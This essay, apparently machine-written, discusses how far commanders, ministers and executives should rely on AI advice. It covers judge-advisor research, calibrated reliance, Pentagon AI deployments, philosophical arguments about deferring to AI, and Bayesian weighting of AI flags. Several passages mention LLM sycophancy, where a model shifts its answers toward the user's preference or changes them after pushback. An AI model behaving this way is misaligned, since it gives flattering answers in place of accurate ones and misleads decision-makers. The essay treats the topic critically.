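# Using AI advice in strategic decisions: how far to rely on it

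## AI advice in strategic decisions: the basic ideas

Commanders, intelligence analysts, ministers and chief executives now get some of their advice from AI systems. Many are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Others combine LLMs with software that reads intelligence reports and military data. These systems answer some questions well and others badly, and the person asking often can't tell beforehand which to expect, so it is hard to decide how far to rely on them.

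One answer is to treat the AI system as a decision adjunct, a source of advice that a decision-maker weighs with other evidence and that has no right to decide. The term describes the system's role, not its quality. A system that everyone obeys is no longer an adjunct, even if a person is formally in charge.

### Judge and advisor

Psychologists study a simplified version of this arrangement, called a judge-advisor system. An advisor gives information or a recommendation to a judge, who alone decides the final answer and is free to ignore the advice. The judge need not outrank the advisor (someone asking a friend which car to buy counts as a judge), but unlike members of a committee, the two never vote or negotiate a joint answer. Experimenters usually assign the roles at random and measure how much the advice affects the judge's final answer. Judges tend to discount advice that is far from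 their own first opinion. They also rely on advice too little when a task looks easy and too much when it is very hard, and most strategic questions are hard.

Advice in this sense can favour an option, oppose one, add neutral information, or help the judge organise the decision without favouring any option. In practice, these types can be hard to separate. Software that lists three courses of action and puts one at the top in green has produced a recommendation, even if the manual describes the display as information.

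In the 1990s, researchers working on Raven and CoRaven, programs that filtered battlefield data for military planners, already treated the software as the advisor and the commanding officer as the judge. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, describes the same set-up as a standard way to study how people use AI advice.

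The analogy between an LLM and a human advisor has limits. Unlike a human advisor, who can lose a job over bad advice, an LLM has nothing to lose. LLMs are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to want or believe, so a judge who reveals a preference in the question may get it back as advice. A judge can also keep the formal right to decide but stop exercising it, like a general who signs whatever the system proposes. Philosophers speak of preemption when someone lets an authority's verdict replace their own reasons instead of adding it to them.

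### What makes a setting strategic

A strategic setting is one in which the stakes are high, decisions are rarely repeated, feedback is late or missing, and other parties respond to what one does. Trust in AI is easier to build when the work is routine. US Army Cyber Command, for example, which runs and defends the Army's networks, began building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that human teams check the agents' work daily, retrain them where needed, and widen their autonomy as they prove reliable. For now, a human stays in the loop on everything. A sensible manager treats a new employee the same way, and the approach works because the same tasks recur, people can check the results, and an error caught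 the same day usually does little harm.

People learn how far to trust an advisor by letting it be wrong about things that don't matter much. They can't do this with a decision like whether to blockade a port, where a mistake could do serious harm. They can test an AI system on smaller questions, but that doesn't show how well it would advise on a blockade.

An advisor consulted on only a few decisions has hardly any track record. One that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, barely better than a coin toss, will still get five in a row right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A leader who has consulted an advisor in five crises and found it right every time therefore has rather weak evidence that it is any good. To be 95% confident that it errs less than 5% of the time, the leader would need to see 59 correct answers without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Even that calculation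 assumes that the questions are similar and the errors independent, which is rarely true of crises.

Late or missing feedback makes it hard to judge AI advice, even in the few cases available. If a government reinforces a border on a system's advice and no attack follows, the reinforcement may have deterred an attack, or nobody may have been planning one. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the reinforcement. Sound advice can also end badly through bad luck, so even a known outcome is an unreliable guide to the quality of the advice.

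Adapting opponents undermine the record itself. A good score last year predicts a good score this year only if the situation that produced it persists, and an opponent has every reason to see that it doesn't. An essay on AI in military headquarters in the defence publication War on the Rocks points out that an adversary can exploit officers' deference to a system without ever touching the software, by feeding it decoy formations and spoofed signals. (Cyber Command has opponents too, so the contrast isn't perfect. It does at least get to look again tomorrow.)

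Exercises are the usual substitute for a track record, but they can mislead. The same essay describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system and human planners built courses of action for the same kind of operational problem. The system took less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of its solutions viable. The humans took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. But a single vendor had cleaned and normalised the data beforehand, the test was a two-week sprint, and "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and force composition. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Evaluators can check whether a plan respects the fuel supply, but a viability score doesn't show whether it would beat an enemy who can respond, which is the strategic question.

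### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People often confuse trust, reliance and trustworthiness in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goal under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it does what its users need in their situation. Any one of these can be present without the others. For example, an officer may distrust a system but follow it because there is no time to do anything else, while a colleague may think highly of it but never use it. Raees and Papangelis conclude from the experimental literature that trust measurements are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much they trust it.

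The idea that trust should match capability comes from research on automation and predates LLMs by decades. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it through Muir's 1987 model of how users might calibrate their trust in decision aids. Two later works gave the field most of its vocabulary. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it when it would help), and used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a task without regard to the people who must work with the result. Lee and See (2004) developed what Mehrotra and colleagues regard as the first conceptual model of appropriate trust. In that model, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and resolution is how finely trust tracks differences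 in capability. Someone who trusts a system moderately whether it is working well or failing may be well calibrated on average but has no resolution.

Changing what people believe about a system doesn't always change how they use it. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

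For reliance, the basic bookkeeping fits in a two-by-two table.

| | The judge follows the advice | The judge rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. One cause of underreliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person.

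A hypothetical example shows why both errors matter. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A judge who always follows it also gets 90 right and makes 10 errors of overreliance. A more discerning judge rejects six of the ten wrong answers but also three correct ones, and gets 93 right. A suspicious judge rejects nine of the ten wrong answers but also 30 correct ones, and gets 69 right, far fewer than the judge who always followed the system.

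The average of 90 may also combine very different results in different situations. Suppose 80 of the questions were routine and 20 arose in a crisis, and the system was right on 79 of the routine ones and 11 of the others. Its conditional reliability, meaning how often it is right in a given kind of situation, is then about 99% in routine work and 55% in a crisis. Calibrated reliance means relying on the system more when that figure is higher and less when it is lower. The judge would follow the system almost without question in routine work but give it very little weight in a crisis, when the stakes are highest.

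The table has two weaknesses as a guide to action. One is that "follows" covers both judges whom the advice persuaded and judges who would have given the same answer anyway. As Raees and Papangelis stress, agreement with a system is therefore little evidence of its influence. Most of the 22 studies in their review address this by splitting the decision into steps, typically recording the judge's own answer before showing the advice.

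The other weakness, which is worse for strategic settings, is that somebody has to know whether the advice was right. An experimenter has an answer key, but a minister making a decision doesn't know which row of the table applies and may never find out. The minister can try to estimate two other quantities. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of advice is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a system would warn of an attack in eight out of ten cases where one is coming and in four out of ten where none is, the ratio is two, and a warning should raise a careful reader's estimate of the risk only modestly. The action threshold is the probability above which acting is better than waiting, given the harm each kind of error would do. A warning that leaves an attack unlikely can still justify raising the alert level if doing so would cause much less harm than being caught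 unprepared.

### What the tools do now

The largest deployment with good public figures is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial LLMs. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reported over a million unique users two months later. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). By then the department claimed more than 1.7 million users, out of a workforce of over 3 million. In late September a senior official said the platform had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

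Those counts don't measure trust or reliance, because people will log in to a platform they have been ordered to use. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) notes that a Navy memorandum of January 2026 made GenAI.mil the mandatory generative-AI platform for certain sensitive unclassified work and required commands to move to it by 30 April.

Much of the early work was routine. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes users who liked the platform for memos, slides and award packages, and others who doubted its accuracy or its value beyond such chores. The example closest to strategy is an operations order, which sets out who does what in a campaign. The department told Congress in May that nine writers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete one for an exercise in six weeks, where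 a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. This is the department's own account, and it doesn't cover the quality of the plan. Although the platform, according to Military Times, handles only unclassified work and officials don't intend its models for combat, an operations order still determines much of what a commander later thinks about.

By November 2026 a Pentagon task force was building AI agents alongside the units that would use them. Its lead, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said that one agent had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 and another had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. At the same event Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical system that is given maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans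 and asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days. It may produce an assessment that no single document contains. Lee was worried about secrecy, but the case also shows why provenance matters, since an officer could not check the assessment by opening one document. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which steps, human or machine, produced it.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, is much closer to the decision. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among its intended uses. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". (DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)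 The network builds on technology behind the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and battle-management software. Officials say that it does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. As described, it is a judge-advisor system. The announcement promises rigorous testing but gives no figure for how often the options are sound, and a commander who receives them in seconds may feel some pressure to choose as quickly.

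In business the arrangement is usually less formal. A manager might ask a chatbot for three ways to enter a market, and the case against each, without the company ever having formally procured an AI advisor. An Atlanta Federal Reserve survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, run from November 2025 to January 2026, suggests that such use was common but light. Rai's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds* reports that more than two-thirds of them used AI in a typical week, for about an hour and a half on average. Light use may still influence major decisions, because an hour and a half is enough time to ask about an acquisition.

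Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported in October on a later survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, gives figures from the same survey, in which the firm Charter questioned 5,002 people who use AI at work. One in three managers and executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. These attitudes are self-reported, and the sample excludes people who don't use AI. But if the attitudes even partly carry over into behaviour, the people with the most authority to overrule an AI system may be the least inclined to do so.

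## Should AI advice replace one's own judgement or be added to it?

An executive who trusts AI more than their own judgement could even stop using that judgement on questions the AI answers and adopt its conclusions instead. Philosophers debated whether such deference to an advisor is rational long before AI could give advice, and the case for it is stronger than it first appears.

### The case for replacement

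The idea of preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about practical authority, the authority to tell people what to do. In one of his examples, two people agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute, and she rules after hearing both sides. If the loser then weighs her ruling against the merits of his case, he has missed the point of going to an arbitrator. Her ruling already reflects those merits, so he would be counting them twice. Raz thought that people have good reason to accept an authority when following it would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than their own judgement would.

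Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this from action to belief. If a doctor is more likely than her patient to be right about the patient's illness, her diagnosis should replace the patient's own reasons for believing one thing or another. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the same view to machines as AI preemptionism, the view that when an AI system is a recognised authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Lange takes this view seriously but eventually rejects it. It appeals most when a layperson has no view of their own, or has conflicting reasons and no good way to sort them out.

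The main support for replacing your own judgement with AI advice is the track-record argument. If an advisor is reliably better than you, mixing your own opinion into its answers will sometimes pull you away from the better answer and make you less accurate overall.

Suppose an advisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who always follows it also gets 80 right. If she instead overrides it in ten cases picked at random, she loses eight correct answers and gains two on average, which leaves her with 74. The track-record argument is strongest when overrides are blind like this. But if she overrides it in ten cases where it is right only 30% of the time, she loses three correct answers and gains seven, which leaves her with 84.

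On yes-or-no questions, she gains by overriding the advisor only where it is right less than half the time. Finding cases where it does worse than usual is not enough. If she overrides it in ten cases where it is right 60% of the time, she gets four of them right instead of six, and her total falls from 80 to 78.

This advisor gives four correct answers for every wrong one, so a user does better than accepting every answer only if she is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The user who reached 84 rejected 7 of the 20 wrong answers (35%) and 3 of the 80 right ones (just under 4%), a ratio of about nine. With an advisor that is right 95% of the time, she would need a ratio above 19, and the same rejection rates would lower her accuracy. The case for preemption therefore gets stronger as systems improve, unless their users also get better at spotting errors.

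Going by the arithmetic, neither side is right in general. The answer depends on whether the user can recognise the weak cases, which has to be tested in experiments on how people respond to AI advice.

### One more piece of evidence

Jennifer Lackey and several other philosophers defend the rival position, the total-evidence view. On this view, an expert's word is evidence, often very strong, that a person should weigh with everything else they know. How to weigh it is a question for probability theory.

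According to Lange, Lackey's main worry is that preemption can trap people in communities with bad authorities. People who set aside their own reasons whenever an authority gives a view also set aside the reasons that might have shown them that the authority was bad. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because an AI system can also shape what its users see. An analyst who reads only the reports that a system ranks highest will probably find that those reports support the system's assessment.

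An AI system treated as an authority may also lack information that its user has. For example, an ambassador might have had dinner with a foreign minister last night and come away convinced that the minister was bluffing, which no database contains. Lange worries that a system with an impressive record encourages its users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account when it hasn't.

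Lange's remaining objection is that someone who defers to an opaque model, such as a doctor using one for diagnosis, replaces their own reasoning with only a verdict. This seems right for a classifier that outputs a label. It applies less well to LLMs, which can give reasons on request, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Lange proposes a rule instead. The user should defer to a system that has earned it, but withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

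- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider

This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. The user defers by default, and the rule sets out when to stop deferring, not how much weight to give each consideration. A preemptionist could accept most of the list. Defenders of preemption for human experts, such as Constantin and Grundmann, already allow for reasons to doubt a source's credibility, and the conditions about domain, errors and rival authorities all look like such reasons. The main disagreement is over the ambassador, because Lange would let her private evidence count against the system's conclusion. A strict preemptionist would reply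 that people too easily believe they have information the system lacks, and that most of them will override it blindly.

Lange suggests that the decision-maker could also give the system the missing information and ask again. That is sensible if she can share the information with the system, which she may not be able to do if it is secret. But LLMs are prone to sycophancy, so the answer may change just because she pushed back. A revised answer that agrees with her is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

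For strategic decisions, though, preemption has a more basic difficulty, because the track-record argument depends on evidence of past performance that strategic advisors hardly ever have. Lange himself thinks that few current AI systems meet the requirements for justified deference. His examples of systems that come close are narrow, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation, and nobody has validated a system on blockades. A preemptionist can fairly reply that the minister's own record on blockades is no better, but that is a reason to use both sources and be modest about the result, and it doesn't justify replacing either with the other.

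A system's good record on neighbouring questions gives only limited reason to defer to it on a new one. In *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, Keren (2025), though a preemptionist, distinguishes the ability to identify an expert from the ability to identify which of the expert's judgements are authoritative, because authority has a much finer-grained scope. For example, a system that excels at counting vehicles at a depot from satellite images would be an authority on how many there are, but not necessarily on why they are there.

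### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

All of this assumes that an AI system could be an epistemic authority, which is roughly a source that is much better placed than you to know about some subject and can help you find out about it. Some philosophers think this assumption is confused. Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate something, and it is doubtful that current AI systems intend anything.

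Rico Hauswald has made the best-known case on the other side, which Bell (2026) summarises in a philosophy thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Hauswald points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs and give no testimony, so he proposes that an epistemic authority is anything whose outputs or features indicate the truth of a claim strongly enough that one ought to believe it. An accurate AI system would qualify, whether or not it has a mind. This definition is attractive because it considers only what a person who wants true beliefs should care about. If a system detects tumours better than any radiologist, a patient gains little by asking whether it really believes that there is a tumour.

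Bell objects that the definition is too broad. A tree's rings are a very good indicator of its age, so they would count as an epistemic authority too, and the concept would mean nothing more than reliability.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems have neither, however accurate their predictions are. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice of the paper from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, adds that on their view AI can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. They hold that a hybrid, meaning a person who has successfully made an AI system part of how they think, can become a full expert and authority. This view has practical appeal for a headquarters or a ministry, which would test and trust the analyst working with the system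 and would not defer to a good system in the hands of someone who can't use it.

This argument is strongest, at least for strategic use, when the situation is unfamiliar. Someone who understands why a method works has some chance of noticing when it will stop working, while a system that is merely accurate may carry on in the same way after an opponent has changed the situation. But this is a reason to doubt how reliable the system will be next time, so it affects how much weight its advice should get, and a defender of Hauswald could accept it without giving up the definition. How much a given model understands also keeps changing, so it would be unwise to base a policy on it.

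Replying to Hauswald, Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that LLMs can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility and nobody can hold them accountable. This is a weak reason not to believe their answers. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable either, and people are right to believe its readings. Accountability gives human experts a motive to be careful, but a long and relevant record of correct answers could make up for an LLM's lack of that motive.

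Bell doubts that settling the definition would help anyone decide which of two disagreeing AI systems to believe. He recommends treating the system as if it were a human witness and asking the usual questions about track record, consensus among sources and bias, while watching for places where the comparison fails. Ferrario (2026) also moves away from authority in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. People rely on trains, tides and microwave doors without attributing goodwill to them, so he starts from reliance and asks that it be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can objectively do. In his account, trust is measured by how efficient the reliance is, so a user who can safely spend little effort on monitoring trusts the system a great deal. This describes a well-tested tool well, but in a strategic setting nobody has the feedback that would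 show when it is safe to stop monitoring.

### Great weight, no right to decide

If anything can preempt a person's own judgement, Bell's tree rings can. A forester who guesses that a tree is 150 years old and then counts 200 rings should drop her guess entirely. But the count doesn't settle whether she should fell the tree next to it.

How far a piece of advice should change one's beliefs (its evidential weight) is a separate question from who has the right to decide what to do. Debates about AI advice often confuse the two by assuming that a system that is usually right should be in charge, or that a system that isn't in charge should get little weight. Clients nearly always accept their lawyer's view on whether a contract is valid, but they still decide whether to sign it. Similarly, an AI system's advice can deserve more weight than anyone else's even if the system has no authority.

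Accountability is a strong reason for keeping the decision with a person, though it did little to show that AI advice isn't good evidence. A parliament can question a minister, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a similar problem in research. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check, and the usual justification is that they trust each other as people who must answer for what they do. That justification doesn't fit opaque AI systems, even when they are reliable. A government that let an AI system decide on war would also be relying on something that can't answer for its decisions, with more at stake.

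The choice also depends on values. Two ministers can accept a system's estimate of a 30% chance of invasion and still disagree about whether to mobilise, because only one of them thinks being caught unprepared would be far worse than alarming a neighbour for nothing. If the system also recommends mobilising, its recommendation includes a trade-off between those harms, whether or not anyone chose it. The system's skill at predicting invasions is no particular reason to trust it on that trade-off.

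Using AI advice to supplement human judgement also leaves room for people to object. Writing about misinformation, *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that relying on AI systems, or on expert consensus fed into them, risks overconfidence in fallible authorities. It recommends that AI support argument among people instead of cutting it short. Inside a government, nobody has to answer an official who thinks the system is wrong if its verdict settles the matter. When the verdict is advice, someone has to adopt and defend it, so the official's objection is at least heard.

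Lange also argues for human control on grounds of accuracy alone, because someone has to notice when the system is outside its domain or has missed something. This argument is more fragile than the others because it holds only if the person can notice these failures. Accountability and values would still be reasons for human authority even if the person added nothing to accuracy.

One objection to the human veto is that it makes decisions worse if the person can't recognise the weak cases. The user who dropped from 80 correct answers in every hundred to 74 did so by exercising meaningful human control. If the questions were about where to send ambulances or whether a convoy was hostile, the extra errors could kill people. Someone who defends the veto on grounds of accountability should acknowledge that it can do this harm.

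If wrongly acting is much worse than wrongly holding back, the remedy is to raise the threshold for action in every case, rather than to veto some recommendations at random. Suppose that a system recommends action in 100 cases and is right in 80 (again, the numbers are invented). Vetoing ten at random stops, on average, two mistaken actions and eight justified ones. This is worthwhile only if a mistaken action does more than four times as much harm as missing a justified one. But if it does, nobody should act on an 80% chance of being right in any of the 100 cases.

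A better answer is that having the right to decide doesn't oblige anyone to use it often. A commander can keep the final say and still follow a well-tested system by default on a class of routine questions, because she has compared its record on them with her own. She remains answerable for that policy and can withdraw it. She shouldn't treat each override as proof that she is in control. The objection is strongest where there are many similar cases and results come back quickly, because there one can show that overrides do harm. For a decision like the blockade, nobody can show whether the veto helps or hurts, so the reasons for leaving the veto with an accountable person are more or less unopposed.

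### Gans's AI strategist

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, builds a formal model around a similar distinction in *AI as Strategist* (2025), a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. He presents it as a thought experiment about what would follow if an AI system took charge of a firm's strategy. He assumes that AI is better where data is plentiful and people are better where judgement matters more, but concedes that this division partly reflects stereotypes about people and machines.

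The model extends work by Eric van den Steen, who defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". A firm faces several connected decisions, such as a retail chain's choice of markets, store format and product range. Each decision has an option that would be best if it were the only decision, and the firm also earns more when the decisions fit together. A manager is responsible for each decision. The strategist, human or AI, can affect a decision through control or influence. A strategist with control has formal authority, so the firm carries out its choice. A strategist with influence recommends an option, and the manager either follows the recommendation or does what he would have done anyway.

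For a single decision, leaving aside how it fits with the others, suppose the strategist is right with probability *s*, the manager is right with probability *m*, and the manager follows the strategist's recommendation with probability *a*. If the strategist controls the decision, the firm gets it right with probability *s*. If the strategist only influences it, that probability is *as* + (1 − *a*)*m*. Formal authority therefore adds (1 − *a*)(*s* − *m*).

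Suppose the AI system is right 90% of the time and the manager 70% (these numbers are invented too). If managers follow its recommendations 60% of the time, the firm gets 82% of decisions right, and giving the system formal authority to decide would add eight percentage points. If they follow them 95% of the time, the firm gets 89% right, and formal authority would add only one point.

Gans then assumes that as data gets richer, the system becomes more accurate and managers agree with it more often. When data is poor, the system is hardly better than the managers, so giving it formal authority adds little. When data is rich, the system is much better, but managers can see that and follow it anyway, so it needs less formal authority. The value of formal authority therefore follows an inverted U as data gets richer, peaking where the system is already good but managers don't yet believe it.

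Control can also help by making decisions fit together. In one of Gans's examples, a strategist who knows less about store formats than the manager in charge of them still adds value by choosing a format that suits the market. This benefit also shrinks as managers become more willing to follow advice.

Gans's algebra contains two slips, though neither reverses his main result. His formula for the value of an announcement uses the manager's chance of being right even when the manager follows the strategist, which conflicts with his earlier rule, used above. In an example about entering a new market, he prints 0.16 where his expression gives 0.32.

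He bases his advice to firms on the curve. Where judgement dominates, people should make strategy with AI as an advisor. In the middle zone, which he suggests includes the choice of production technology, AI should have formal authority under human oversight. Where data is rich, as in managing inventory, AI should work through influence while people keep formal control "for accountability".

For this question, the model's weak point is how it represents the manager. Like the blind overrider, he follows or rejects recommendations regardless of whether they are right, so control by a better strategist can never do worse than influence. A manager who mostly rejected the bad recommendations could beat both the system and his own unaided judgement, like the user who got 84, and taking away his discretion would then lower the firm's results. The model leaves out this kind of manager, and it also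 leaves out disagreement about values, since it counts only revenue.

The argument that a good AI system needs little formal authority assumes that people come to agree with it because it has shown that its advice is good. If people follow it because it is fluent, or because everyone else does, it can have nearly as much influence as formal authority would give it, even on questions where it hasn't shown that its advice is good. So a low need for formal authority doesn't mean that the system has little power.

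In the middle zone, Gans's advice conflicts most directly with treating AI as an adjunct. Suppose a system predicts mobilisations from rail traffic fairly well, but officers keep ignoring it. The model implies that the system should have authority, because good advice is being wasted. That waste is a real drawback of underreliance. But Gans also lists ways to make an AI strategist more credible without giving it formal control, including a documented record of past recommendations and people who can explain its analysis to those who must act on it. These measures would address the same problem and leave the decision to the officers.

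## How much weight a recommendation deserves

Officers who keep the final say must still decide how far a recommendation should change their minds, and then whether that change is enough to justify acting. Each decision takes a short calculation that doctors have used for decades to interpret test results.

Suppose a coastguard has an AI tool that flags suspicious cargoes. One cargo in 500 is illicit. The tool flags 95% of illicit cargoes and wrongly flags 3% of lawful ones. It has just flagged a ship's cargo.

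### From a flag to a probability

A flagged cargo has about a 6% chance of being illicit, not 95% as readers might assume. The easiest way to see this is to count what happens to 100,000 cargoes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Lawful | 2,994 | 96,806 | 99,800 |

The tool raises 3,184 flags, of which 190 (6.0%) are on illicit cargoes. The share is this low because lawful cargoes are so much more common that the 3% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of illicit cargoes it correctly flags.

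The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability that a flagged cargo is illicit is P(flag | illicit) × P(illicit) / P(flag), where the bar means "given". The probability that it is lawful is P(flag | lawful) × P(lawful) / P(flag). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(flag) and leaves:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a chance of one in 500 is odds of 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.03, or about 32. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 1 to 16, which is the same 6%. The probability is still low, even though the flag is good evidence, because the odds were very low to begin with.

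Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people give too little weight to those starting odds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Physicians often give a much higher figure. In the paper's experiment, 46 online participants diagnosed fictitious patients with an AI system's help. When the system's training data contained too many cases of dengue fever, its bias and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were few and had no medical training, but a cargo-screening tool trained on data from a notorious smuggling port could plausibly cause the same problem at other ports.

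Now suppose the ship is in an unfamiliar region, where the tool wrongly flags 15% of lawful cargoes. The likelihood ratio falls to about 6, and a flagged cargo has a 1.3% chance of being illicit. The tool still catches 95% of illicit cargoes and the flag looks the same on the screen, so officers who don't know the local false-flag rate can't notice the difference.

### From a probability to a decision

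Let *p* be the chance that the cargo is illicit. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly acting, meaning how much worse it is to board a lawful ship than to leave it alone, and let *H* be the cost of wrongly holding back, meaning how much worse it is to let an illicit cargo through than to stop it. Boarding has an expected cost from error of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and holding back has one of *p* × *H*. Boarding is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

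*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) traces the action threshold to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer about when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

If wrongly boarding does four times as much harm as wrongly holding back (say, because the ship is registered in a touchy neighbouring country), the threshold for boarding is 4/5, or 80%. A flag that means 6% is far below that. Even if wrongly holding back did four times as much harm as wrongly boarding, the threshold would be 20%, and the flag alone still wouldn't justify boarding.

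A flag may justify a less harmful step, such as asking for the ship's papers by radio. If asking does one-fiftieth of the harm of failing to ask when the cargo is illicit, it is justified when the chance of illicit cargo is above about 2%. Officers should then ask about every flagged cargo in familiar waters, where 6% of flagged cargoes are illicit, but not in the unfamiliar region, where 1.3% are.

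When nobody can put numbers on costs like these, Nixon and colleagues suggest working backwards from the probability, *p*. Action makes sense only if wrongly holding back is at least (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as wrongly acting, which at 6% is about 16 times. In one of their cases, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms also has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting. People who can't agree on the cost of an incident at sea may still agree on whether it is more or less than a sixteenth of the cost of a missed shipment.

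It is easy to confuse estimating a probability with deciding whether to act on it. Morgan and colleagues found in 2021 that medical practitioners widely overestimated the probability of disease. Nixon and colleagues propose, though they haven't tested it, that the practitioners were reporting how ready they were to act, which already took into account the harm of a missed diagnosis. A tool that labels a ship "high risk" may likewise combine the probability of a problem with the harm of missing it. If it does, an officer who then applies her own threshold counts that harm twice.

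### Second opinions

A 6% chance of illicit cargo is too low to justify boarding without more evidence. Suppose an informant at the port of loading knows nothing of the tool and is 20 times as likely to name a ship with illicit cargo as one with lawful cargo. If she names this ship, the odds are multiplied by 20 and the chance rises to about 56%. That is still short of 80%, but one more independent source with a likelihood ratio of just over 3 would be enough.

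Suppose the officers also ask an LLM about the ship, and it reads the tool's flag in the file and agrees that the cargo is suspicious. It would have given the same answer whether or not the cargo was illicit, so the answer's likelihood ratio, given the flag, is 1, and the chance that the cargo is illicit doesn't change. Officers who mistook the answer for a second independent flag would put the chance at 67% before hearing from the informant and 98% afterwards. They would then board the ship believing the chance was 98%, when the evidence supports only 56%.

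Most second opinions fall somewhere between repetition and independence, and the evidence suggests that those from LLMs are often closer to repetition than their different brand names imply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about the same size, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, whereas averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by two-thirds. Some of the correlation may be shared bad luck, since forecasters who all rightly thought an event unlikely will all be wrong if it happens.

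Bad luck can't explain similar results on questions with settled answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at about 0.9 between repeated answers from the same model and about 0.6 between different models. If the errors had been independent, pooling 15 models would have cut their bias to about a quarter, but in the main experiment pooling didn't reduce it at all.

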